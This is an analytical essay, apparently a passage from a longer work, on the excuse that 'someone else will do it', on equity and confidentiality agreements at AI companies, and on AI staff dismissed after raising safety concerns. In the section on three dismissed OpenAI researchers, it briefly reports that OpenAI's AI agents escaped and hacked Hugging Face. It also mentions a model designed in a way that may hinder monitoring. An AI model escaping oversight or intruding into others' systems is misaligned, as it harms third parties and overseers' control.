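"If I don't do it, someone else will" can be both an accurate prediction and a convenient excuse. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) tested whether people behave worse when they can use this excuse. Participants could either take €10 and have a healthy mouse killed, or give up the money and save the mouse. They learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment.

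A working-paper version of the study, Falk and Szech (2017), reports results for 252 participants, mostly university students. Of those who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. In these groups, 58.6% took it, and every mouse died. With 41.4% refusing, the formula gives a chance of more than 99.9% that at least one member of a group of eight will take the money, so the total loss was almost certain.

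Participants' beliefs about what others would do made a large difference to their choices. Of the 17 people in the groups who guessed that nobody else would take the money, and so that their own choice would decide the outcome, only one took it. Among those who believed they had no chance of affecting the outcome, about 18% still turned the money down. Like the developer whose *k* is negative, they gave up €10 just to avoid taking part.

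Falk and Szech repeated the test with 481 people who could keep €10 or have €15 donated to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight where one selfish choice cancelled the whole donation, 58.3% kept it when members chose simultaneously and 72.1% when they chose one after another. The difference between the two group versions could be due to chance. In the sequential version, members who chose first behaved much like people deciding alone, while almost nobody gave up the money after learning that an earlier member had kept it. A developer who hears that a colleague has already agreed to do the work is in a similar position to those later members.

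Self-deception, in which participants convince themselves they are replaceable because they want the money, probably explains little of the effect. Falk and Szech asked 87 outsiders to predict the results, paying them for accuracy, and the outsiders' beliefs were very similar to the participants'. The effect is moderate. In the mouse experiment, being in a group shifted the choices of about one person in eight.

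The evidence from markets is more contested. In a 2013 experiment by Falk and Szech, buyers and sellers bargained over money knowing that a deal would kill a mouse. In the University of Bonn's press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk called the logic that someone else will trade anyway "a general characteristic of markets." In the market, 75.9% of people were willing to kill a mouse for €10 or less, compared with 45.9% of people deciding alone. But the traders had played repeatedly, while the people deciding alone had chosen only once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main result, and their additional treatments suggested that repetition was the cause.

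Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, argued that these early markets were a poor test anyway, because a trader who held back reduced the number of trades. To deal with the problem of repetition, they had people who decided alone make as many decisions as those who traded. Each trade in their experiment cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. When each person could make only one trade, 16% attempted trades that brought them tiny gains and did comparatively large harm. When any trader could serve the whole market, so that others could make the trades one person declined, 83% did. Participants disapproved of the trades about equally in both markets. They also traded more when the experimenters led them to believe that more of the others were trading, which is good evidence that replaceability itself changed their behaviour.

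A clear social norm may make people less likely to excuse an act by saying that someone else would do it anyway. In a working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), Bartling and Özdemir reported that people did not use this excuse when a norm marked the selfish act as immoral, but did when no norm existed. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) claimed only that the data were consistent with norms having this effect. That caution seems right, because most of Ziegler and colleagues' traders went against a norm they apparently shared. If norms do help, the excuse would probably be weaker for a hiring tool that discriminates, which most people condemn, than for newer risks on which AI developers have no settled view.

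Holzmann (2026) found in experiments that when people have an excuse available, they think selfish behaviour is more common and more acceptable. Excuses may therefore also lower *s* in the refusal formula for everybody.

None of these experiments put anyone's career at stake, and the sums were small. Participants in the main group experiment also couldn't argue with one another or explain their refusal to anyone who could change the outcome. A developer can do both, so the results probably understate what a refusal can achieve inside a company, even if they are right about how tempting the excuse of being replaceable is.

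### Does the excuse justify taking part?

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover considered whether being replaceable is a good excuse. His example is a scientist who could take a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this research, but correctly believes that someone else will otherwise take the job. Glover found the argument very hard to answer for anyone who judges actions by their consequences, though it seems to excuse almost anything, including running a gas chamber, since someone else could always be found to do it.

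A common reply is to ask what would happen if everybody acted that way. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thought this reply failed. The scientist is proposing only that people accept jobs working on chemical weapons when an equally qualified person would otherwise take them. If everyone followed that rule, the outcome would be the same as if the scientist alone did.

Glover put more weight on side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can look for more useful research, whereas the other candidates may not care whether their work is useful. Refusing on principle may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against the research without seeming hypocritical. Each refusal can make the next one easier, an effect Glover called a spiral. The side effects are weaker for a scientist with no influence, a large family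 and poor prospects of other work, and Glover accepted that such a person might be justified in taking the job.

Glover considered the plan of taking a bad job in order to do it slowly, but distrusted it. The plan requires constant deception, which is hard to confine to one part of a person's life. An engineer in Widder and colleagues' study followed much the same plan by deliberately building a poor way to get around spam filters.

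Developers can also excuse themselves by saying that their own contribution is tiny. Glover's answer to this excuse was firmer. He imagined 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, to ease their consciences, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, yet the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one lunch. By the same reasoning, an engineer who makes a harmful product 1% worse cannot count that share as zero. However, the principle does not settle cases where another engineer would have made the product worse by the same 1%.

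Some philosophers reject this calculation entirely and hold that what matters is what a person does themselves. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to take part in them. Bernard Williams had defended a related idea with the case of a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If the traveller shoots one, the soldiers will free the rest. Williams thought it was at least not obvious that the traveller should shoot. Glover replied that a person who refuses keeps their own hands clean while others suffer the consequences, in this case the nineteen captives who could have been saved. He added that we can admire the character of someone who refuses and still think the decision wrong.

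An objection based on fairness seems to me stronger than Glover allowed.

In a company, colleagues share the risk of objecting, which the scientist's case leaves out. Glover thought that someone who stops helping to push a car wrongs the others because they have to push harder, whereas a person who doesn't vote doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), notes for an ethics course, answers that leaving the work to others can be unfair even when it adds nothing to their burden. Developers who stay silent probably do add to their colleagues' burden, since a manager can dismiss one objector more easily than five.

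### When the replacement is not equivalent

"Someone else will do it" usually means that someone else will do it equally well, equally soon and in the same way, and each of these can be false. A company may have thousands of applicants but only two people who understand how a particular system works. If one of them refuses to work on it and the other has an even chance of refusing too, the first person's refusal prevents the work half the time.

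Scarce skills also make dismissal more expensive for the employer, as in the example where hiring from outside cost $750,000. But they don't necessarily make it easier to speak up, because companies pay more for scarce skills, which gives the developer more to lose. If scarcity halves the added risk of dismissal from 20% to 10% but doubles the job rent from $1.5 million to $3 million, the expected loss is still $300,000. The developer is better off only if rival employers would match most of that rent.

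A developer who refuses to work on a product may delay it even if the company finds a replacement, but the delay is valuable only if the developer is right about the product. Suppose the hiring tool would wrongly reject 100 applicants a week and the company needs six weeks to replace the developer. The refusal spares 600 people. The employer might answer that its human recruiters wrongly reject 150 people a week, in which case the delay leads to 300 more wrongful rejections than launching on time.

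A refusal can also be better evidence of a developer's sincerity than an ordinary complaint. Developers risk little by complaining, so a manager may not know how seriously to take a complaint. A developer who accepts an expected loss of $300,000 is almost certainly sincere. The developer could still be wrong, but the refusal may be enough to make a busy manager look at the test results.

A departure also changes who does the work. In the earlier example with the $100 bonus, the company would lose 100 hours of testing over a 50-week year if an indifferent developer replaced the concerned one. This gives a conscientious developer a reason to stay, and perhaps to avoid objections that would lead to dismissal. But a developer who stays also spends 48 hours a week on features, and if they are better at the job than their replacement would be, the harmful product improves faster.

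## What does a developer risk by speaking out?

The developer in the earlier example stood to lose a job rent of $1.5 million, mostly in shares. At the largest AI companies, the real sums can be much bigger. A dismissed developer's salary stops soon afterwards, but their shares may be forfeited, kept or frozen, depending on what they signed when they joined.

### Salary, visa, lawyers and reputation

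Lost salary is the easiest loss to bear for a developer in demand. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) puts Anthropic's base pay for staff software engineers at $320,000 to $405,000 and names Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as competitors for the same talent. A dismissed engineer who takes three months to find an equivalent job at one of those companies loses about $90,000 in base pay, then earns about as much as before.

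An engineer on a visa who loses their job for speaking out may also have to leave the country. The H-1B, a common US visa for skilled workers, depends on an employer's sponsorship. Someone who loses the job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. An engineer partway through an application for permanent residence may also have to repeat some of it with the next employer.

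Legal costs can begin before any dispute, because a careful developer will pay a lawyer to explain what a confidentiality agreement allows them to say. A dispute may then go to arbitration, a private hearing with a binding result. OpenAI's agreement for job applicants, for example, sends most claims to a single arbitrator and requires each person to bring their claim individually. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, so either side may reasonably prefer it. But under terms like these, people with the same complaint can't share the cost of one case, and their colleagues may never learn the outcome.

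Damage to reputation is the hardest loss to estimate. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that one applicant described Anthropic's interview questions to Axios only anonymously, for fear of hurting future job opportunities, even though the applicant was not alleging any wrongdoing. A new employer can't easily tell a person who reported a real danger from one who will quarrel with any manager. Other employers, however, may see a record of dissent as a recommendation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Nolan (2026) quotes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* as a critic of Anthropic, went on to co-found an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

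### Shares that a developer does not yet own, or cannot sell

Companies usually promise a new employee shares and transfer ownership in stages, which is called vesting. Anyone who leaves early keeps the vested shares and forfeits the rest. Employers do this to give new engineers, who take months to become useful, a reason to stay.

Employees who leave forfeit more unvested stock value if the share price has risen. Suppose an engineer joins with a $1.6 million grant that vests evenly over four years. After one year, the unvested shares are worth $1.2 million at the original price, or $3.6 million if the price has tripled. A rival might match the original grant, but only $1.2 million of the new one would vest over the next three years. Leaving would therefore cost the engineer $2.4 million over that period.

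Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, forfeited all his shares in the company. He told Mills (2026) that he had been there for four months and that no shares vested before six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He also said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would do in future.

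Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they have no public market. Employees often have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for buyers to purchase shares at a set price. Anthropic planned one in February 2026 at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Gülen (2026) reported that it was also open to former employees and could total $5 billion to $6 billion. A company that decides who may take part in such sales has power even over people who left years ago.

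### The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which resembled shares, and many employees earned more from these than from their salaries. They could sell the units only in tender offers that OpenAI hosted. The papers they signed on joining said that departing employees would lose their units, including vested ones, unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days. A general release is normally a waiver of legal claims, so few people worried about it.

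In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that the document OpenAI gave departing staff contained a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage of Piper's report that Willison reproduces. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that some people had as little as a week to sign.

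Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity. He estimated that this was at least 85% of his family's net worth. A non-disparagement agreement can forbid a former employee to voice an opinion based entirely on public facts. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but he still had to protect the company's secrets under the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining.

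The company backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on X and wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then published papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company sweeping power over former employees' equity, Business Insider reported. His signature shows that he approved the papers, but not that he read every clause. Business Insider also quoted Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, calling a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

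OpenAI wrote to former staff, saying it had not cancelled any vested units and would not. It released most of them from their non-disparagement agreements and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Former employees could still fear being excluded from tender offers until June, when CNBC reported that OpenAI would give them the same sales limit as current staff.

According to OpenAI, nobody ever lost vested equity for refusing to sign. But departing employees could not know whether the company would carry out its threat, and most people would hesitate to risk their savings by refusing.

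In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's staff agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. This allegation was more serious than one of banning public criticism, because it concerned reports to the government. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

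### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

Kokotajlo helped to organise the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its first demand, a direct response to the exit agreements, was that AI companies stop making or enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks, and not punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits. The 13 signatories also wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Finally, they asked that staff be allowed to discuss risks openly as long as they protected trade secrets.

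The fourth and most far-reaching demand was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one existed, but said staff should be free to go public as long as none did.

Whistleblower law mostly protects reports of illegal conduct. A researcher who thinks a new model might help someone build a biological weapon may have no illegal conduct to report, however great the danger. What the researcher can safely say then depends largely on the confidentiality agreement they signed.

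Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accusations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements may be one reason for the lack of detail. If so, outsiders could not judge whether the undisclosed information would have supported the warning. Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

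### What staff agree to now

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements in some severance deals. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024, said the company was removing the terms, and promised not to enforce old ones against people raising safety concerns. The 2025 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public safety framework, commits Anthropic to leaving people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose the existence of any non-disparagement clause it offers them. These promises at OpenAI and Anthropic cover the worst feature of the 2024 agreements, but few of the contracts are public, and OpenAI's terms became known only because somebody leaked them.

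Confidentiality has proved much more durable. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (October 2026), Ivan Vendrov described his time at the company from late 2022 to May 2023. He openly criticised its direction, but more than three years later he still chose which memories to share partly according to the spirit of the confidentiality agreements he had signed.

In one of those memories, an FBI agent told an all-staff meeting that Anthropic was probably already a target of several foreign intelligence agencies. This helps explain why companies insist on confidentiality, since a company in that position can't let each employee decide which technical details are safe to publish. It is difficult for a developer to speak out under these rules because the evidence for a danger is often in the same document as details that a rival or a spy would want.

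### When the staff own part of the company

Shares affect dissent partly because employees fear losing them. Companies also pay in shares to make employees want what shareholders want, and this works even on people whose jobs and shares are safe.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 shows how much money employees can have in their employer's shares. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined holdings of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the seven co-founders, whose shares were worth about $140 billion at the offer price, the average for everyone else is nearer $17 million. Early employees probably hold far more than recent ones, so a typical holding may be smaller. But someone with $17 million in shares would lose $170,000,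 or about half a year's base pay, if the price fell by 1%.

Suppose an employee who owns $17 million of the company's shares wants to delay a launch, and the delay would lower the share price by 2%, costing them $340,000. If they are a junior engineer whose objection has a 2% chance of succeeding, their expected loss on the shares is only $6,800, which is small compared with the risk of dismissal. An executive with the same holding who can simply order the delay would lose the full $340,000. Part-ownership therefore probably influences the people who decide more than those who object, unless it also changes what the objectors believe about the danger.

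Owning shares can also encourage a developer to speak up inside the company. If a hidden flaw could cause a scandal that would cut the share price by 20%, every employee with shares has a reason to get it fixed early, but much less reason to tell a newspaper.

A lock-up prevents existing shareholders from selling for a fixed period after a listing, so that heavy selling doesn't push the price down. Most holders of Anthropic shares face a lock-up of up to 180 days and the co-founders one of up to 365, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). AsiaOne reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A lock-up takes no vested shares away, but it leaves staff exposed to changes in the price until they can sell. Anthropic's share price fell from $97.17 at the first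 day's close to $87.64 at the close two trading days later, a paper loss of $953,000 for anyone with 100,000 shares.

The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reported that Anthropic had considered making rank-and-file staff sell shares through preset trading plans. These plans fix the timing of sales in advance, which protects employees from accusations of insider trading. They would also stop a worried employee from selling quickly before speaking out.

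About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its programme for donating some of this wealth to charity, and Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in shares. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer employees. A pledge reduces the donor's personal stake in the share price, but a donor who cares about the charities still has an unselfish reason to want the price to stay high. If a longer-serving employee pledges shares worth $1 million, charities stand to receive $4 million, and a 10% fall in the price would cost them $400,000. The co-founders' separate pledge to give away 80% of their shares is not legally binding, and the listing documents describe it as "voluntary, revocable".

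Employees also have a formal say in how Anthropic is run. Under the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they receive a special class of stock that has no financial value but carries votes on certain limited matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, while the employees who could help overrule them have a very large one but also know far more about its models.

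Anthropic's leaders seem to recognise the problem. Mills reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, and that interviewers have asked candidates how they would feel if a decision made for safety sent the stock to zero. This is a weak test, since candidates can easily claim not to mind, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching.

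### Does wealth make dissent cheaper?

There is a good argument that wealth makes it easier for developers to speak out. An engineer who has already sold $5 million in shares can pay a mortgage and a lawyer without the next salary cheque, and gaining or losing another $1 million matters less to them than to a colleague with no savings. On this view, developers who have just joined have the most to fear, because their shares have not yet vested.

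There is little evidence that secure wealth makes it easier to leave. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. This is consistent with the claim, but people who have worked somewhere for years also know more and may have more confidence in their own judgement. Coxon's case fits both explanations, because he gave up his Anthropic shares but still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Kokotajlo's case fits the wealth explanation poorly, because he risked most of what his family owned.

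The staff response to Anthropic's tender offer also suggests caution. Employees offered fewer shares than the buyers wanted, according to TenderOffer.co (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Many kept their shares instead of turning some of their paper wealth into cash. This proved profitable when the company listed nine months later at about $1.5 trillion. But employees' wealth doesn't make them independent of their employer while it still depends on the company's share price.

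The end of the lock-up in spring 2027 will be a better test, because thousands of people will become able to sell their shares at about the same time. If locked-up wealth has kept them quiet, public criticism from current and former staff should increase in the following months. A wave of resignations alone would prove little, since people also quit when they become rich enough to stop working.

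## What happened to AI employees who objected?

Since 2020, several AI employees have lost their jobs after objecting to their employer's actions. The employers nearly always gave an unrelated reason, which the employees disputed. Most of the evidence that could settle these disputes has stayed inside the companies.

### Early cases at Google and OpenAI

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In November 2020 Google managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or to take Google employees' names off it. She asked who had criticised the paper, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. She also wrote to an internal mailing list criticising the company's record on diversity. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect.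 Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant research and fell short of the company's standards.

Mitchell reportedly used scripts to search her work emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Even if Google was right, the breach resulted from the dispute. Someone who expects retaliation has good reason to collect evidence, and doing so may break the company's rules. Gebru later founded a research institute, and Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

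OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had leaked. In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing a sensitive detail. He described this as normal practice at the time. He had also sent board members a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and said the company told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure.

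### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In October 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman announced an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. Ryan Beiermeister, the company's vice-president of product policy, opposed it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that she also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence.

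TechSpot reported that a male colleague had accused Beiermeister of sex discrimination. OpenAI gave her this as the reason for her dismissal, which it said was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false" in a statement that The Currency reprinted from *The Wall Street Journal*.

OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objections, a point stressed by Sayidali and her co-authors, who want stronger whistleblower laws. The timing suggests retaliation, but it would be the same if a colleague had happened to complain about her that autumn. An employer has to take a discrimination complaint seriously, even if the accused person has objected to a forthcoming product. It also has good reason not to publish its findings, because doing so could expose the colleague who complained.

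OpenAI shelved ChatGPT's adult mode indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, investors and advisors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* added that the company's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the feature. OpenAI's age checks were also mistaking about 12% of minors for adults, which could have given some 12 million of its 100 million weekly underage users access to adult mode.

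Beiermeister's opposition therefore looks well founded, but this doesn't explain why she lost her job. A person can be right about a product and still have mistreated a colleague, and a company can retaliate against someone whose objection is mistaken.

### Devin Kim and xAI

*Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026) gives the fullest account of any of these disputes, but only from Devin Kim's side. Kim's lawyers filed it in a California court on 9 June 2026.

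Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and built software that its researchers used to collect training data. xAI promoted him that December, the same month he complained that safety was getting too few resources. He made the complaint to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had become his manager, and to Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. In January and July 2025 he warned colleagues that Grok, xAI's chatbot, might help people make bombs or biological weapons. He and Hendrycks also began studying whether Grok treated racial groups differently, and he told Ba that Grok was biased. According to Kim, Ba's view was that "AI safety is useless."

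On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. xAI blamed bad code. Kim says the real cause was that xAI, instead of fixing the underlying model, had tried to correct a supposed political bias with clumsy instructions. He moved to the safety team full time and in August sent xAI's legal department a report on discrimination in the model.

Kim updated Musk on the project on Friday 12 September and was due to present the work to xAI's leaders the following week. On Monday, Ba told him it was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks told Ba there was no basis for the decision. Kim wrote to Musk that night to ask for his job back but got no reply.

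Kim was dismissed three days after he spoke to Musk, and Ba allegedly kept changing his explanation when Hendrycks argued with him later that evening. Both details support Kim's claim of retaliation. But Kim had been complaining for nine months by then, and xAI had let him move into full-time safety work during that time, which makes the case less clear. The court papers' account of what Ba said that evening is also second-hand. It comes from Hendrycks, who is not a neutral witness because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim as its president the week before the suit.

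Kim also alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting. If so, the stated reason could have been a pretext even if nobody at xAI minded his objections.

Kim says Musk wanted proper safety testing and Ba ignored him. According to Kim, Ba misdescribed a coding model in August 2025 to avoid tests that European Union law required, until Musk stepped in. If this account is accurate, Ba was the agent who went against his principal's wishes, and Kim served the principal by exposing it. Musk did not answer Kim's message, which fits this account less well, though an owner may back a manager's staffing decision without agreeing with the manager about safety.

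xAI and its owner, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The suit came three days before SpaceX planned to list its shares, when bad publicity could do the most damage. Kim may have chosen the date for that reason, but doing so would not make his account less accurate.

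### The three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Hugging Face was one of the companies that OpenAI's escaped AI agents hacked in July. OpenAI gave two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to internal records to investigate. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, published a detailed report in late August.

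Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with separate posts on X and an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The letter also made recommendations about outside evaluators and keeping models' reasoning readable to people. OpenAI said it agreed with those recommendations, and the dispute is about why it dismissed the three employees.

Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. He says the company's head of safety told him OpenAI no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said on X that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. The letter says the company's policies for the investigation were still "being developed in real time" and that he made every effort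 to follow them.

OpenAI's public position differs from what Korbak says he heard. The company said it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, meaning that people can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading its written reasoning. He says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. The letter says he kept his managers informed, coordinated the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling of information went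 beyond work with an outside evaluation group, but did not say what else it involved.

Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email account, which OpenAI had given her for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it did not, and the executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI has not publicly responded to the details of this account, though it told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once.

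OpenAI defended firing three safety researchers, saying in a statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). In the same statement, it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). An unnamed research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

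The researchers acknowledge the outside contacts and the opened email but deny that any of this broke the rules at the time. Their account and OpenAI's are closer than they sound, because it can be unclear how even a clear duty of confidentiality applies to an unprecedented investigation. In that situation, a careful employee might ask before sharing anything, and a careful employer might warn someone who had misjudged the limits before dismissing them, unless the breach was serious. OpenAI has not said how serious the alleged breaches were.

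OpenAI also had strong reasons to be strict. On 1 September, *The Information* had published leaked information about one of OpenAI's newest models, whose design may make it harder to monitor. The three deny being the source and say the leak damaged their own work. People who work with outside investigators can also disclose more than most employees.

It is also uncertain whether this was a case of ethical dissent. Beiermeister opposed a particular product and Kim wrote reports on a particular model, but none of the three has described losing their job for objecting to a specific decision. Balesni claims more broadly that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the "Pacing the Frontier" petition popularised, but that alone is unlikely to explain her dismissal, since 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition.

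Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives had written to Altman asking him to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. Their letter adds pressure but isn't evidence of what happened.

| Employee | Concern, and who heard it | Time to departure | Employer's stated reason | Main public evidence | What followed |
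|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Google | Demand to withdraw a paper; managers and a staff mailing list | About two weeks | She had resigned | Emails and statements from both sides | Founded a research institute |
| Mitchell, Google | Treatment of Gebru; colleagues and the public | 11 weeks after Gebru left | Took confidential data | Google's statement and press reports | Joined Hugging Face |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Weak security; board members | Some months | Leaked information | His own interview | OpenAI denies a link to his memo |
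| Beiermeister, OpenAI | Adult mode and child safety; colleagues | Under three months from the announcement | Sex discrimination | Press reports and her denial | OpenAI shelved the product |
| Kim, xAI | Bias and weapons risks; his manager, the legal department and Musk | Nine months from first complaint, three days from last meeting with Musk | Project "not working out", by Kim's account | His court complaint | Sued in June 2026 |
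| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI | No specific objection made public | About a month after METR's report | Mishandled sensitive information | Their letter and posts, OpenAI's statements | Still in dispute |

### Why outsiders can seldom tell retaliation from a fair dismissal

In most of these cases, the public knows only that an employee raised a concern, the company later accused them of breaking a rule, and the employee denied it. These facts would probably look the same whether the company was using the rule as a pretext for retaliation or had caught a real offender.

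A dismissal can also be retaliation even when the accusation is true. Over a year, plenty of employees forward a document to the wrong person or keep access to a system they no longer need. A manager who wants to get rid of a critic may only have to find a breach that the company would forgive in anyone else. The best evidence would be how the company treated people who did the same thing but hadn't objected to anything. That evidence is in personnel files, which the company has legal and ethical reasons to keep private and which the dismissed employee usually can't see either.

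A single case tells an outsider little about why an objector was dismissed. Suppose 100 employees at one company raise a serious concern in the same year. The company dismisses 4% of all its staff each year for genuine misconduct, so four of the 100 would have lost their jobs anyway. Managers dismiss another four for objecting and find a pretext for each. Outsiders see eight objectors dismissed, each over an alleged breach that the employee denies. Someone who always assumed retaliation would be wrong in half the cases, as would someone who always believed the company.

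Suppose that employees raise 100 objections. Managers act on 30, overrule 62 without dismissing anyone, and dismiss the objector in the other 8 cases, all of which become public. Hardly anyone outside the companies hears about the first 92, because an employee who gets a launch postponed has no reason to call a journalist. If the press reports one of the successful objections, the public knows of nine objectors, eight of whom lost their jobs. Objecting then seems to end in dismissal 89% of the time, although the real rate is 8%.

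That 8% is still twice the rate for misconduct alone, which suggests retaliation, but only the company has the numbers. Even the company couldn't be certain, because with a true rate of 4%, chance alone would produce eight or more dismissals among 100 people about one year in 20. Objectors may also differ from their colleagues. Safety researchers, for example, handle more secret material and talk to more outsiders than most engineers do, so they have more opportunities to break rules about handling information.

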